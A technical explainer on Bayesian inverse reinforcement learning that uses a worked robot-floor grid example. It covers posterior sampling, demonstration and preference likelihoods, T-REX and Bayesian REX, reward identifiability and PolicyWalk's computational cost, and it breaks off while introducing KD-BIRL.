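# Bayesian inference of reward functions from demonstrations and preferences, and its scaling to high-dimensional control

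## What is inferred, and why as a distribution

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. Its success is measured by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. A person has to write this rule, but for many tasks nobody can. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but didn't believe they could state with any confidence how much weight each factor should get. Showing someone how to drive is much easier, so inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem and infers the reward function from the behaviour.

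Most large applications infer a single reward function, called a point estimate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives route-finding in Google Maps and cars in heavy traffic as examples. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed keeping many candidate reward functions and giving each a probability. A grid of nine squares can show why this might be useful.

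### A robot, a dock and a carpet

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action.

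Take a household robot on this floor:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | start | | dock |
| **2** | | | carpet |
| **3** | | | |

The robot can move north, south, east or west. Moves always succeed, except that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is, and γ is 0.9. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used the same rules for the small test grids in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Here, reaching the dock also ends the episode.

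A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step that has passed. If the dock has a reward of 10, every other square has a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9, going east twice from A1 gives a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards:

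Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected optimal return from the next state)

Suppose the robot stands at C3. Going north takes it over the carpet to the dock in two moves, so the optimal Q-value of north is 0.9² × 10 = 8.10. Going west, it reaches the dock in four moves, for an optimal Q-value of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56. The best action is the one with the highest optimal Q-value, here north.

Two features describe each square: one for "is the dock" and one for "is the carpet". The reward is a weighted sum of them. Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives the trajectory's feature counts. Abbeel and Ng discount each step and take the expectation under a policy; Brown and colleagues add up the steps without a discount. With the discount, the northern route from C3 has a dock count of 0.81 and a carpet count of 0.9, so its return is 0.81 × (dock weight) + 0.9 × (carpet weight). The western route through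 B3, B2 and B1 has counts of 0.656 and 0. The counts don't depend on the weights, so once they are computed, scoring a route under another reward takes one multiplication per feature.

### The inverse problem

Now the reward function is unknown, and the rest of the problem stays the same. A person steers the robot east from A1 to B1 and east again to the dock, and the task is to infer the reward function from this behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem in this form, with observed optimal behaviour as the input. The evidence can also be a set of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories, as in the work of Brown and colleagues.

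One candidate is the dock-only reward, which gives 10 for the dock and 0 for everything else. Another is the carpet-averse reward, which is the same except that it gives −10 for the carpet. East twice is the unique best route from A1 under both, because the shortest way to the dock avoids the carpet. At C3, which the person never visited, the best actions differ. Under the dock-only reward, the robot should go north, which is worth 8.10, rather than west, which is worth 6.56. Under the carpet-averse reward, north is worth 0.9 × (−10 + 9) = −0.90 and west is still worth 6.56, so the robot should go west, around the carpet. The best action changes when the carpet's reward falls below −1.71, and the demonstration contains no information about whether it does.

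Repeating the same demonstrations would not single out one reward. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), point out that infinitely many rewards make any given policy optimal, including every constant reward, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Formal results describe which rewards a given kind of data can never distinguish. Bajgar and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, give this ambiguity as their first reason for distrusting a point estimate. Their second is that people supply a limited number of demonstrations, and a small sample leaves doubt even about things that a larger one would settle.

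An algorithm that returns one reward has to break the tie by preferring small weights or a wide margin over other policies. It then gives the robot an instruction for C3 without marking it as a guess.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

The Bayesian treatment starts with a prior P(R), the probability of each candidate reward before anyone has looked at the evidence D. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability of that evidence if R were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior over rewards:

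P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the sum of the numerator over all candidates, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The prior can encode what is already known about the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

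Computing the likelihood requires a model of how the person chooses actions. A common assumption is that the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow reward, and at β = 0 the person acts at random. In our example, we set β = 0.2, which describes a rather careless demonstrator. We also add a third candidate, the carpet-seeking reward, which gives 10 for docking and 2 for each step on the carpet. Under this reward, the robot does best to stay on the carpet forever, since with a discount factor of 0.9 that is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, twice the reward for docking.

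At A1 under the dock-only reward, the optimal Q-values are 8.10 for east, 7.29 for each of the two moves into a wall, and 6.56 for south. The exponentials give east a probability of 0.291. The same calculation gives east a probability of 0.307 at B1, so the likelihood of the whole demonstration is the product of the two, 0.089. The carpet-averse reward gives the same Q-values at these two squares and therefore the same likelihood. Under the carpet-seeking reward, east at B1 is worth only 9, compared with 16.2 for south, and the likelihood drops to 0.027.

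| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock-only | 0.40 | 0.089 | 0.0358 | 50.6% |
| Carpet-averse | 0.30 | 0.089 | 0.0268 | 37.9% |
| Carpet-seeking | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.0081 | 11.5% |

The demonstration lowers the probability of the carpet-seeking reward from 30% to 11.5% and leaves the odds between the dock-only and carpet-averse rewards at 4 to 3, unchanged from the prior. With a more careful demonstrator (β = 1), the probability of the carpet-seeking reward falls below 0.1%, but the odds between the other two are still 4 to 3. The posterior about the carpet at C3 therefore comes mostly from the prior. Bayesian inference cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty here, though the posterior makes it explicit.

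### The MAP reward, the mean reward and the whole posterior

A robot must still act, and the two usual ways to reduce the posterior to one reward lead to different actions in this example. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward is the most probable candidate, which is dock-only, and with it the robot goes north from C3. The mean reward is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. It assigns 10 to the dock and −3.56 to the carpet, which is below −1.71, so the robot goes west.

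Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected policy loss. Policy loss is the return that a robot gives up, under the true reward, by following its learned policy instead of the optimal one. The result holds because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. On the grid, the expected loss from C3 is 2.09 for the mean reward's policy and 3.76 for the MAP reward's. They also object to the MAP reward because posteriors over rewards tend to have several peaks, and the tallest may represent the rest badly.

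Choi and Kim argue for the MAP reward over the posterior mean, using a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4; the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and moving right is the best action everywhere. They supplied the optimal action for every state and centred the prior on the true rewards, but the optimal policy for the mean reward still chose the wrong action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it chose the wrong action in two states. The MAP reward gave the correct policy both times. They explain that the mean also averages over infinitely many rewards that contradict the demonstrations.

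The theorem and the chain are compatible. The theorem is about loss averaged over the posterior, while Choi and Kim ask whether the policy reproduces what the expert did. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the mean is the better choice on average. In the chain the expert never errs, but the likelihood allows for errors, so the posterior still includes rewards that a stricter model would have ruled out. On larger grids, Choi and Kim found that the MAP reward gave a smaller policy loss than the mean in all four settings with the true Gaussian prior and in three of four with a uniform prior. That result is harder to interpret, because they estimated the mean from a finite number of samples and found the MAP reward with a gradient method, so sampling error may explain some of the gap.

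Either way, a single reward leaves out that the two leading candidates value the carpet differently, which is the most useful fact in the table. The robot needs the whole posterior to notice this and either ask about it or take the route that is tolerable under both.

### Drawing from the posterior: the Metropolis algorithm

With three candidates, P(D) is a sum of three numbers. With a continuous weight for each of dozens of features it is an integral that nobody can compute in general. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets round it by drawing a long sequence of rewards, each dependent on the one before, in which every reward turns up about as often as its posterior probability warrants. The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm:

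1. Propose. Take the current reward and change it a little at random, for instance by adding a small bell-curve draw to each weight. A change and its reverse must be equally likely.
2. Score. Multiply prior by likelihood for the proposed reward.
3. Accept or reject. Divide the proposal's score by the current reward's score. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and if the move fails, record the current reward again.
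4. Repeat, many thousands of times.

On the grid, the chain proposes each of the other two rewards with equal probability. From dock-only, it accepts a move to carpet-averse with probability 0.0268 / 0.0358 = 0.75 and a move to carpet-seeking with probability 0.23. From carpet-averse, it always accepts a move to dock-only. In the long run, the chain spends 50.6% of its time on dock-only, 37.9% on carpet-averse and 11.5% on carpet-seeking. P(D) cancels in the ratio, so we never have to compute it.

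*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in the size of the random change. Large changes mostly land on poor rewards and are rejected, while small ones are accepted more often but produce nearly identical samples. Burn-in discards the early part of the chain, which still reflects its arbitrary starting point. Thinning keeps only every nth sample, so that those kept are less alike. For Bayesian REX, their method for sampling rewards from preferences, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps with a burn-in of 5,000 and kept every 20th sample, which leaves 9,750. The average of the kept samples estimates the mean reward, and the sample with the highest score estimates the MAP reward. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a single set of samples can also supply either estimate.

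### Reading the bad tail: VaR and CVaR

Samples also allow a question about caution: how badly might a policy do, given what nobody knows about the reward? Let the carpet's reward now take any value, and suppose a sampler has returned ten rewards. The northern route from C3 earns these returns under them, from lowest to highest:

−0.9, 2.7, 7.2, 8.1, 8.1, 8.1, 8.1, 9.0, 9.9, 9.9

The mean is 7.02. The value at risk (VaR) at level 0.2 is the 20th percentile, where the bad tail begins. With ten sorted values, this is the second lowest, 2.7. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.2 is the average of the worst fifth, (−0.9 + 2.7) / 2 = 0.9. If the lowest return were −90 instead of −0.9, VaR would still be 2.7, but CVaR would fall to −43.65 because it also depends on how low the returns in the tail are.

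The western route never touches the carpet and earns 6.56 under all ten rewards, so its mean, VaR and CVaR are all 6.56. Maximising the mean sends the robot north, while maximising either tail measure sends it west. The returns in the list vary only because the reward is uncertain, since the robot's moves on this floor are deterministic. If the moves were random, each entry would be the expected return under one sampled reward.

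Brown and colleagues report the 0.05-VaR, which is the 5th percentile. Ten samples are too few to estimate it, but with 9,750 it is near the 488th lowest value, with plenty of samples on either side.

### The order of the work

Applying this method outside a toy grid involves the same decisions in roughly the same order. The first is what evidence to use, because demonstrated actions and compared trajectories need different likelihoods, and one takes far more computation than the other. The second is whether to sample from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. The third is how to get the features. The grid came with two, but a robot with a camera receives pixels, so someone has to find features or learn them. If none of the features represents carpet, no amount of evidence will teach the robot to avoid it. The next step is to check the chain and the posterior it produced. Brown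 and colleagues warn that their safety bounds hold only if the features are good, the chain mixes rapidly and the preferences are accurate. The last decision is whether to use the posterior to choose a policy, to bound how badly a policy could do, or to ask the person about the carpet.

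## Choosing between demonstrated actions and compared trajectories

A person can demonstrate a task by steering the robot, or compare two recordings of it and pick the better one. A demonstration provides a state and an action for every move, while a comparison provides a single preference between two whole trajectories. Each kind of data needs its own likelihood function, and the choice between them largely determines how much computation the rest of the work takes.

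### The two likelihoods

The Boltzmann likelihood treats every demonstrated action as a choice among all the actions available in that state. For a set D of state-action pairs it is

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

The product runs over the pairs in D, the sum runs over every action b, and Q is the optimal Q-value under the candidate reward R. At A1 the formula uses the values of both east and south, and the value of south is the reward collected along the best route from A2. A different candidate reward can change the best route from any square, so an algorithm has to solve the whole control problem again for each candidate. This is quick on nine squares, but Brown and colleagues note that in complex visual tasks, reinforcement learning can need hours or even days to solve the problem once.

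The preference likelihood uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the person prefers trajectory τ₂ to trajectory τ₁, the probability of that verdict is

P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁ | R) = exp(β × R(τ₂)) / (exp(β × R(τ₁)) + exp(β × R(τ₂)))

Here R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along τ, and the likelihood of a set of verdicts is the product over the pairs. Computing this likelihood requires no planning, because both trajectories in each pair already exist. It doesn't require the actions either, so a video of the states is enough.

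Suppose the person watches two recordings that start at C3. In one, the robot goes north over the carpet to the dock, and in the other it takes the western route around the carpet. The person prefers the western route. Under the dock-only reward, both recordings sum to 10 because there is no discount to penalize the slower route, so this preference has a probability of 0.50. Under the carpet-averse reward, the northern and western routes sum to 0 and 10, which gives a probability of 0.88 at β = 0.2. Under the carpet-seeking reward, they sum to 12 and 10, which gives 0.40. This one preference therefore separates the two candidates that the demonstration from A1 could not.

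Both formulas contain a β, but in the preference likelihood it describes how reliably the person recognises the better trajectory. They may do this well even if they steer badly.

The product over pairs also assumes that each comparison is a separate judgment. Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX 12 ranked demonstrations for each Atari game, which make 66 pairs. But a person who sorts 12 recordings produces one ranking, in which the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. Misplacing one recording can make several of the 66 comparisons wrong at once, so the posterior can be narrower than the evidence warrants.

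### T-REX and D-REX

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) finds the point estimate that maximises the preference likelihood. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) represent the reward as a neural network that maps a state to a number. They sum its outputs along each of two trajectories and train the network to minimise the negative logarithm of the preference likelihood with β = 1, so that the better-ranked trajectory tends to get the larger sum. After training, they freeze the reward and run reinforcement learning on it.

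A dozen rankings are little data for a neural network, so T-REX trains on random clips of the ranked trajectories. In simulated robot locomotion, the network trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips. Each clip gets the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some labels are wrong because a good trajectory contains bad moments, but the clips still let the network learn from a few demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator nearly optimal, which ties the learned policy to the demonstrator's level. A reward that instead explains why one poor trajectory ranked above another can favour behaviour better than either, and T-REX often surpassed its best demonstration. Rankings also count against the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal. That reward gives each comparison a probability of one half, so its likelihood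 after 66 comparisons is about 10⁻²⁰.

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) removes the person who does the ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrated actions.
2. Run that policy with several levels of random noise mixed into its actions.
3. Label every trajectory with less noise as better than every trajectory with more.
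4. Run T-REX on these labels and optimise a policy for the resulting reward.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations beat random behaviour and that performance keeps falling as noise increases. It therefore infers that features that become more common with noise are bad, and that features that stay equally common are irrelevant. On the robot's floor, a copy of the person who steered from A1 never touches the carpet, but a noisy copy sometimes strays onto it, so D-REX would learn that carpet is bad even if the person doesn't care about it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects instead that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

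### What the evidence leaves undetermined

Adding a constant c to the reward of every square leaves the likelihood of a preference between two recordings unchanged if they have the same length, because the constant cancels. The northern recording contains three squares and the western one five, so their sums rise by 3c and 5c. With c = 1, the probability that a person with the dock-only reward prefers the western route rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

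If the task never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change the likelihood of the demonstrations, because it adds c / (1 − γ) to every optimal Q-value. On this floor, docking ends the episode, so with any c above 1.11 the robot would do better to wander forever than to dock. Training on clips of equal length, as T-REX does in the locomotion tasks, therefore does not determine c, even though c can decide whether ending the episode is optimal.

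Multiplying the reward by a positive number changes neither the best policy nor the order of any two returns. But it changes both likelihoods when β is fixed, because β and the reward enter the formulas only as a product. Doubling the carpet-averse reward raises the probability of the western verdict from 0.88 to 0.98. Doubling β would have the same effect, so the data can't separate the scale of the reward from how carefully the person chooses.

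The Bayesian REX paper states in its appendix that the ranking likelihood is invariant to affine transformations of the reward, which rescale it and add a constant. Adding a constant leaves the likelihood unchanged only when the compared trajectories are equally long. Rescaling leaves it unchanged if β shrinks as the reward grows, or if the likelihood depends only on the order of the returns. Bayesian REX keeps β at 1 and avoids the problem by fixing the length of the weight vector, so the reward can't be rescaled.

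Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function remain undetectable even with unlimited data. One such change is potential shaping, which assigns each state an arbitrary number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 5 at B1 and 0 elsewhere, entering B1 earns an extra 4.5 and leaving it earns 5 less. On the way from A1 to the dock, the discounted additions sum to 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Shaping shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so even unlimited Boltzmann demonstrations can't reveal it. Comparisons of complete trajectories can't either, provided that Φ is the same in all starting states.

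Demonstrations leave one more ambiguity in the reward if it may depend on where a move ends, because raising the reward for one possible outcome and lowering it for another can leave the move's average reward unchanged. When the reward depends only on the state, as in the robot's floor example, this ambiguity disappears, and Boltzmann demonstrations and noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave the same aspects of the reward undetermined.

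Comparisons of clips of every length can determine the reward completely. Skalse and colleagues prove this by comparing a single step with an empty clip. If people prefer the step with probability p, its reward is (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)). For example, if β = 0.2 and a person prefers a step on the carpet to the empty clip 12 times in 100, the step's reward is about −10. The person's errors supply this information, because someone who never erred would reject the step every time, whether its reward were −10 or −1.

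Errors help in demonstrations too. A Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes takes every action, so it crosses the carpet at a rate that depends on its reward, whereas an optimal demonstrator starting at A1 never crosses it. In practice, a careful person makes errors too rarely for a small dataset to show this rate. Skalse and colleagues also warn that their result relies heavily on the noise having an exact form, which other kinds of error would not have.

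How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Potential shaping does no harm to a policy trained and run in the same environment, because rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same optimal policies. But if a new environment changes the transition probabilities in some states, and the reward depends on the next state, the demonstrations may put almost no constraint on the reward in those states.

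With finite data, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights with a plane. If we treat the western verdict as certain, it excludes every reward with a positive carpet weight. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that a complete ranking of policies leaves a volume of possible rewards no larger than the volume left by knowing only the optimal policy. They also calculate that log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)) random cuts are enough to remove x% of the volume, so seven would remove 99%. They concede that nobody can sample such cuts in practice. Comparisons among similar trajectories cut in similar places, so the number needed will usually be larger.

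### One hundred random grids

Brown and colleagues tested both likelihoods on 100 random 6 × 6 grids, small enough to solve the control problem for every candidate reward. Each grid had four binary features placed at random, and no square ended the episode. Each demonstration lasted 20 steps. For both methods, they set β to 50, optimised a policy for the posterior mean reward and measured the average policy loss. Bayesian IRL here means inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann likelihood, and a random rollout is a trajectory of random moves.

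| Method and evidence | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random rollouts | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random rollouts | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations preferred to random rollouts | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

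The columns give the number of demonstrations. Two ranked rollouts make one comparison, which provides little information about four features, while two optimal demonstrations contain up to 40 actions, each at least as good as its three alternatives. Ten rollouts make 45 comparisons, and from there the methods perform about equally well.

In the experiment, random behaviour, once ranked, was as informative as optimal behaviour. But the rankings came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, and all trajectories had the same horizon, so the problem of the constant did not arise. Equal numbers of trajectories also don't mean equal effort, since a person may need 62 pairwise judgments to rank 20 trajectories, even with the most efficient method.

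The last row shows how Bayesian REX performs when the demonstrations don't vary in quality. All were optimal, and the experimenters labelled each as better than random rollouts. Its loss stayed at 0.034 as they added demonstrations beyond 20, while Bayesian IRL had a loss of 0.006 with 30. Bayesian REX can learn from these comparisons how excellent behaviour differs from random behaviour, but little about finer differences in quality.

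This suggests that demonstrations are the better evidence if the person performs the task nearly optimally and it is computationally feasible to solve the control problem for every candidate reward. If either condition fails, comparisons are better, provided there are more than about five trajectories and they range from bad to good. Where episodes can end early, some of the pairs should be complete episodes of different lengths, because comparing clips of equal length can't determine the constant added to the reward at every step.

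### When the model of the person is wrong

The losses near 3 in the table come from a wrong model of the demonstrator. Setting β = 50 in Bayesian IRL models a demonstrator who almost never errs, but the moves it was given were random. More data didn't help, because it makes a posterior built on a false likelihood more certain but not more accurate. Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that accepts good and bad demonstrations. With 20 ranked rollouts, its best loss was 0.843, when they labelled the top 10% as good and the bottom 10% as bad. Bayesian REX reached 0.006 with the same number of rollouts.

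Some errors in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model robust to an error if every reward it can learn from the resulting data is equivalent to the true one, for instance because it ranks all policies in the same order. A wrong β meets this standard. If the person's β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, unlimited data lead to a reward twice the true one, which still ranks every policy correctly. This holds only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula with some positive β, so it doesn't apply to random rollouts.

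People depart from the formula in more systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated demonstrators with several known biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann model at β = 10. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. One simulated person planned at most four steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without considering another one further away. A Boltzmann agent would take that path only if the near reward were not much smaller than the far one, so the algorithm inferred a preference that the person didn't have.

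*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers to the question of how close the model must be to the demonstrator's actual behavior. It measures the model's error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first theorem covers any problem with continuous actions. It shows that, however small the permitted divergence, there is a demonstrator who stays within it in every state but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights exceeds half its maximum possible value. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, as if a driver strongly preferred a steering angle of 3.1 degrees but not 3.2. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

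Their second theorem is more encouraging, because it limits the expected squared error in the weights to at most (2/c) times the average divergence in the states the person visits. The bound therefore shrinks as the model improves. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change, and it must be positive for every state and action. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a weight rises, it must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues found that small model errors led to small reward errors in grids and in Lunar Lander, a continuous-control game. They tested both simulated biases and real human demonstrations.

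Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes about ambiguity. Hong and colleagues infer a point estimate and assume that the data single out one reward. That assumption fails on the robot's floor, where changing the carpet's reward from −5 to −10 leaves every action probability at A1 unchanged, so there is no positive c and the bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues' theorem covers the parts of the reward that behaviour strongly constrains. It gives no guarantee for the other parts, where a posterior is most useful.

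Better models of people can reduce the problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate review both models of people who discount the future unevenly or dislike risk and attempts to learn such biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the biases and the reward cannot both be learned from the same behaviour just by preferring simple explanations, because this preference always admits degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the reward wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* infers how expert each demonstrator is, which addresses the narrower problem of datasets that mix skilled and unskilled demonstrators.

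Comparisons avoid one of these errors. A demonstrator may not know about an action that the model assumes was available, and the algorithm then wrongly infers that the demonstrator dislikes it. In a comparison, the person sees both options. The Bradley-Terry model can still be wrong about how often people err and on which pairs. Brown, Goo and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated considerable noise in its rankings, but a point estimate can rank trajectories well even when a posterior computed from the same comparisons is too wide or too narrow.

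### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Bayes' rule makes it simple to use both kinds of evidence. If the person's errors in steering and in judging are independent given the reward, the two likelihoods multiply. On the robot's floor the western verdict updates the posterior that the demonstration left behind:

| Candidate | After the demonstration | Probability of the verdict | After both |
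|---|---|---|---|
| Dock-only | 50.6% | 0.50 | 40.0% |
| Carpet-averse | 37.9% | 0.88 | 52.7% |
| Carpet-seeking | 11.5% | 0.40 | 7.3% |

The comparison reverses the odds between the dock-only and carpet-averse rewards, and the robot now goes around the carpet under the MAP reward. The two β values set how much each kind of evidence counts, so if the β for steering is set too high, the steering evidence can outweigh good judgments.

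Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each reveals something that the other can't. They add that most sources seem to leave the same ambiguities within a single environment, and that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity more. The gain from combining sources may thus be small with unlimited data, but it can be large with little data, as in the table, because a comparison can include squares that the demonstrator never visited.

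Palan and co-authors (2019) and Ibarz and co-authors (2018) both combined demonstrations with preference queries. The 2018 method starts from the demonstrated actions and then asks for preferences during training. Brown, Goo and colleagues report that its policies often did much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of queries. They blame a training loss that favours the demonstrator's actions over all others. Multiplying likelihoods doesn't penalise other actions in this way, since a low β allows for mistakes by the demonstrator.

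A joint posterior is hard to compute because even a single Boltzmann factor requires optimal Q-values under every candidate reward, which comparisons alone do not. Turning the demonstrations into comparisons with random rollouts avoids this computation, but it raised the policy loss from 0.009 to 0.034 on the 6 × 6 grids with 20 demonstrations.

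## Sampling rewards when each proposal needs a solved control problem

When the evidence is demonstrations, scoring a proposal is the computationally intensive step of the Metropolis algorithm, because the Boltzmann likelihood requires solving a control problem for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir designed their 2007 sampler, PolicyWalk, to reuse as much of the previous solution as possible. Later methods reduce the computation further, but each involves a trade-off.

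### PolicyWalk

PolicyWalk gives every state its own reward, so a reward function for the robot's floor is a list of nine numbers. Each number moves in steps of size δ, which turns the space of rewards into a nine-dimensional grid. The sampler walks over this grid as follows:

1. Pick a random reward on the grid and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration. This procedure computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches to any action that does better, and repeats until nothing changes.
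2. Propose a neighbouring reward at random, for instance by raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the proposed reward.
4. If some action now beats the one that π picks, run policy iteration again, starting from π.
5. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis rule, then return to step 2.

Suppose δ is 1, the dock has a reward of 10 and the carpet has a reward of −2. At C3 the robot goes west, because west has a value of 6.56 and north has a value of 6.30. If the sampler proposes a carpet reward of −1, the value of north rises to 7.20, and policy iteration has to switch the action at C3 but nowhere else. If the sampler proposes −3, the old policy stays optimal.

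Step 3 is easier than solving the full control problem because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward. They are V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the transition probabilities under π. Once the sampler has this inverse, raising one state's reward by δ adds δ times that state's column of the inverse to the values. The sampler needs a new inverse only when the policy changes.

### Counting the operations

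One update computes one action's Q-value from the value of the next square. The robot has four actions on each of the eight squares other than the dock, so a pass over the floor takes 32 updates. A sampler without PolicyWalk's shortcut could solve each control problem by value iteration, which repeats these passes until the values converge.

Each calculation starts with the dock's value at 10 and every other value at 0. Under the dock-only reward, four passes, or 128 updates, are enough because the furthest square is four moves from the dock. Under the carpet-seeking reward, the robot does best to stay on the carpet forever, and each pass removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Getting every value within 0.01 of the truth then takes 66 passes, or 2,112 updates. A chain of 200,000 proposals would therefore need between about 26 million and 422 million updates for a floor of nine squares.

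A computer can manage that, but larger problems need more computation. Each pass covers more states, random moves add next states to each update, and a longer list of rewards takes more proposals to explore. For an Atari game, where one solution can take hours, even a hundred proposals are too many. PolicyWalk skips most of the passes when the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward, but it still has to check every action in every state, and it doesn't reduce the number of proposals.

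Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, the chain gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps at most proportional to N² log(1/ε). The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this is hardly a restriction, since rescaling all rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because at the same β, smaller rewards imply a more careless demonstrator and give a different posterior. If β grows to compensate, the bound grows exponentially with N. For the robot's floor, with rewards between −10 and 10 and β = 0.2, the bound contains a factor of e⁷²⁰. The proof also treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it varies with the reward. The chain may be much faster than the bound, but the theorem can't establish that.

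Their experiments used randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and one reward per state. The demonstrators were a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy and an agent that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's mean reward was closer to the truth than the reward from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policy lost less value relative to the optimal policy. They compared the posterior with the true distribution only on small problems, such as one with 16 states, so the results at 1,000 states support the accuracy of the mean reward but not of the uncertainty around it.

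### Concentrating on states near the demonstrations

A demonstrated route visits few of the states in a large problem, so it gives little evidence about most of the rewards on PolicyWalk's list. How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, consider the original algorithm too inefficient for even moderate problem sizes, so they focus the inference on states similar to those the expert encountered. In their experiments, this made convergence substantially faster without making the solution worse.

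However, the posterior then provides little information about the rest of the state space. If only the visited squares on the robot's floor counted as similar, the sampler would infer rewards for A1, B1 and the dock, three numbers instead of nine. By ignoring the carpet, it would miss evidence from the demonstration, which made the carpet-seeking reward less likely even though the person never touched the carpet.

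Prior knowledge can help recover the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir tested a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states in simulated adventure games, where a player looks for treasure and avoids guards. It recovered the rewards significantly better than priors that treated each state separately. Such a prior helps only to the extent that neighbouring states have related rewards.

### Estimating the likelihood from solved tasks

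Another way to avoid Q-values is to look up how experts behaved under similar rewards. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes access to demonstrations from several training tasks with known rewards. Its motivating case is medicine, where clinical notes may record the goal of a treatment. The task is to infer a new clinician's goal from a few patients.

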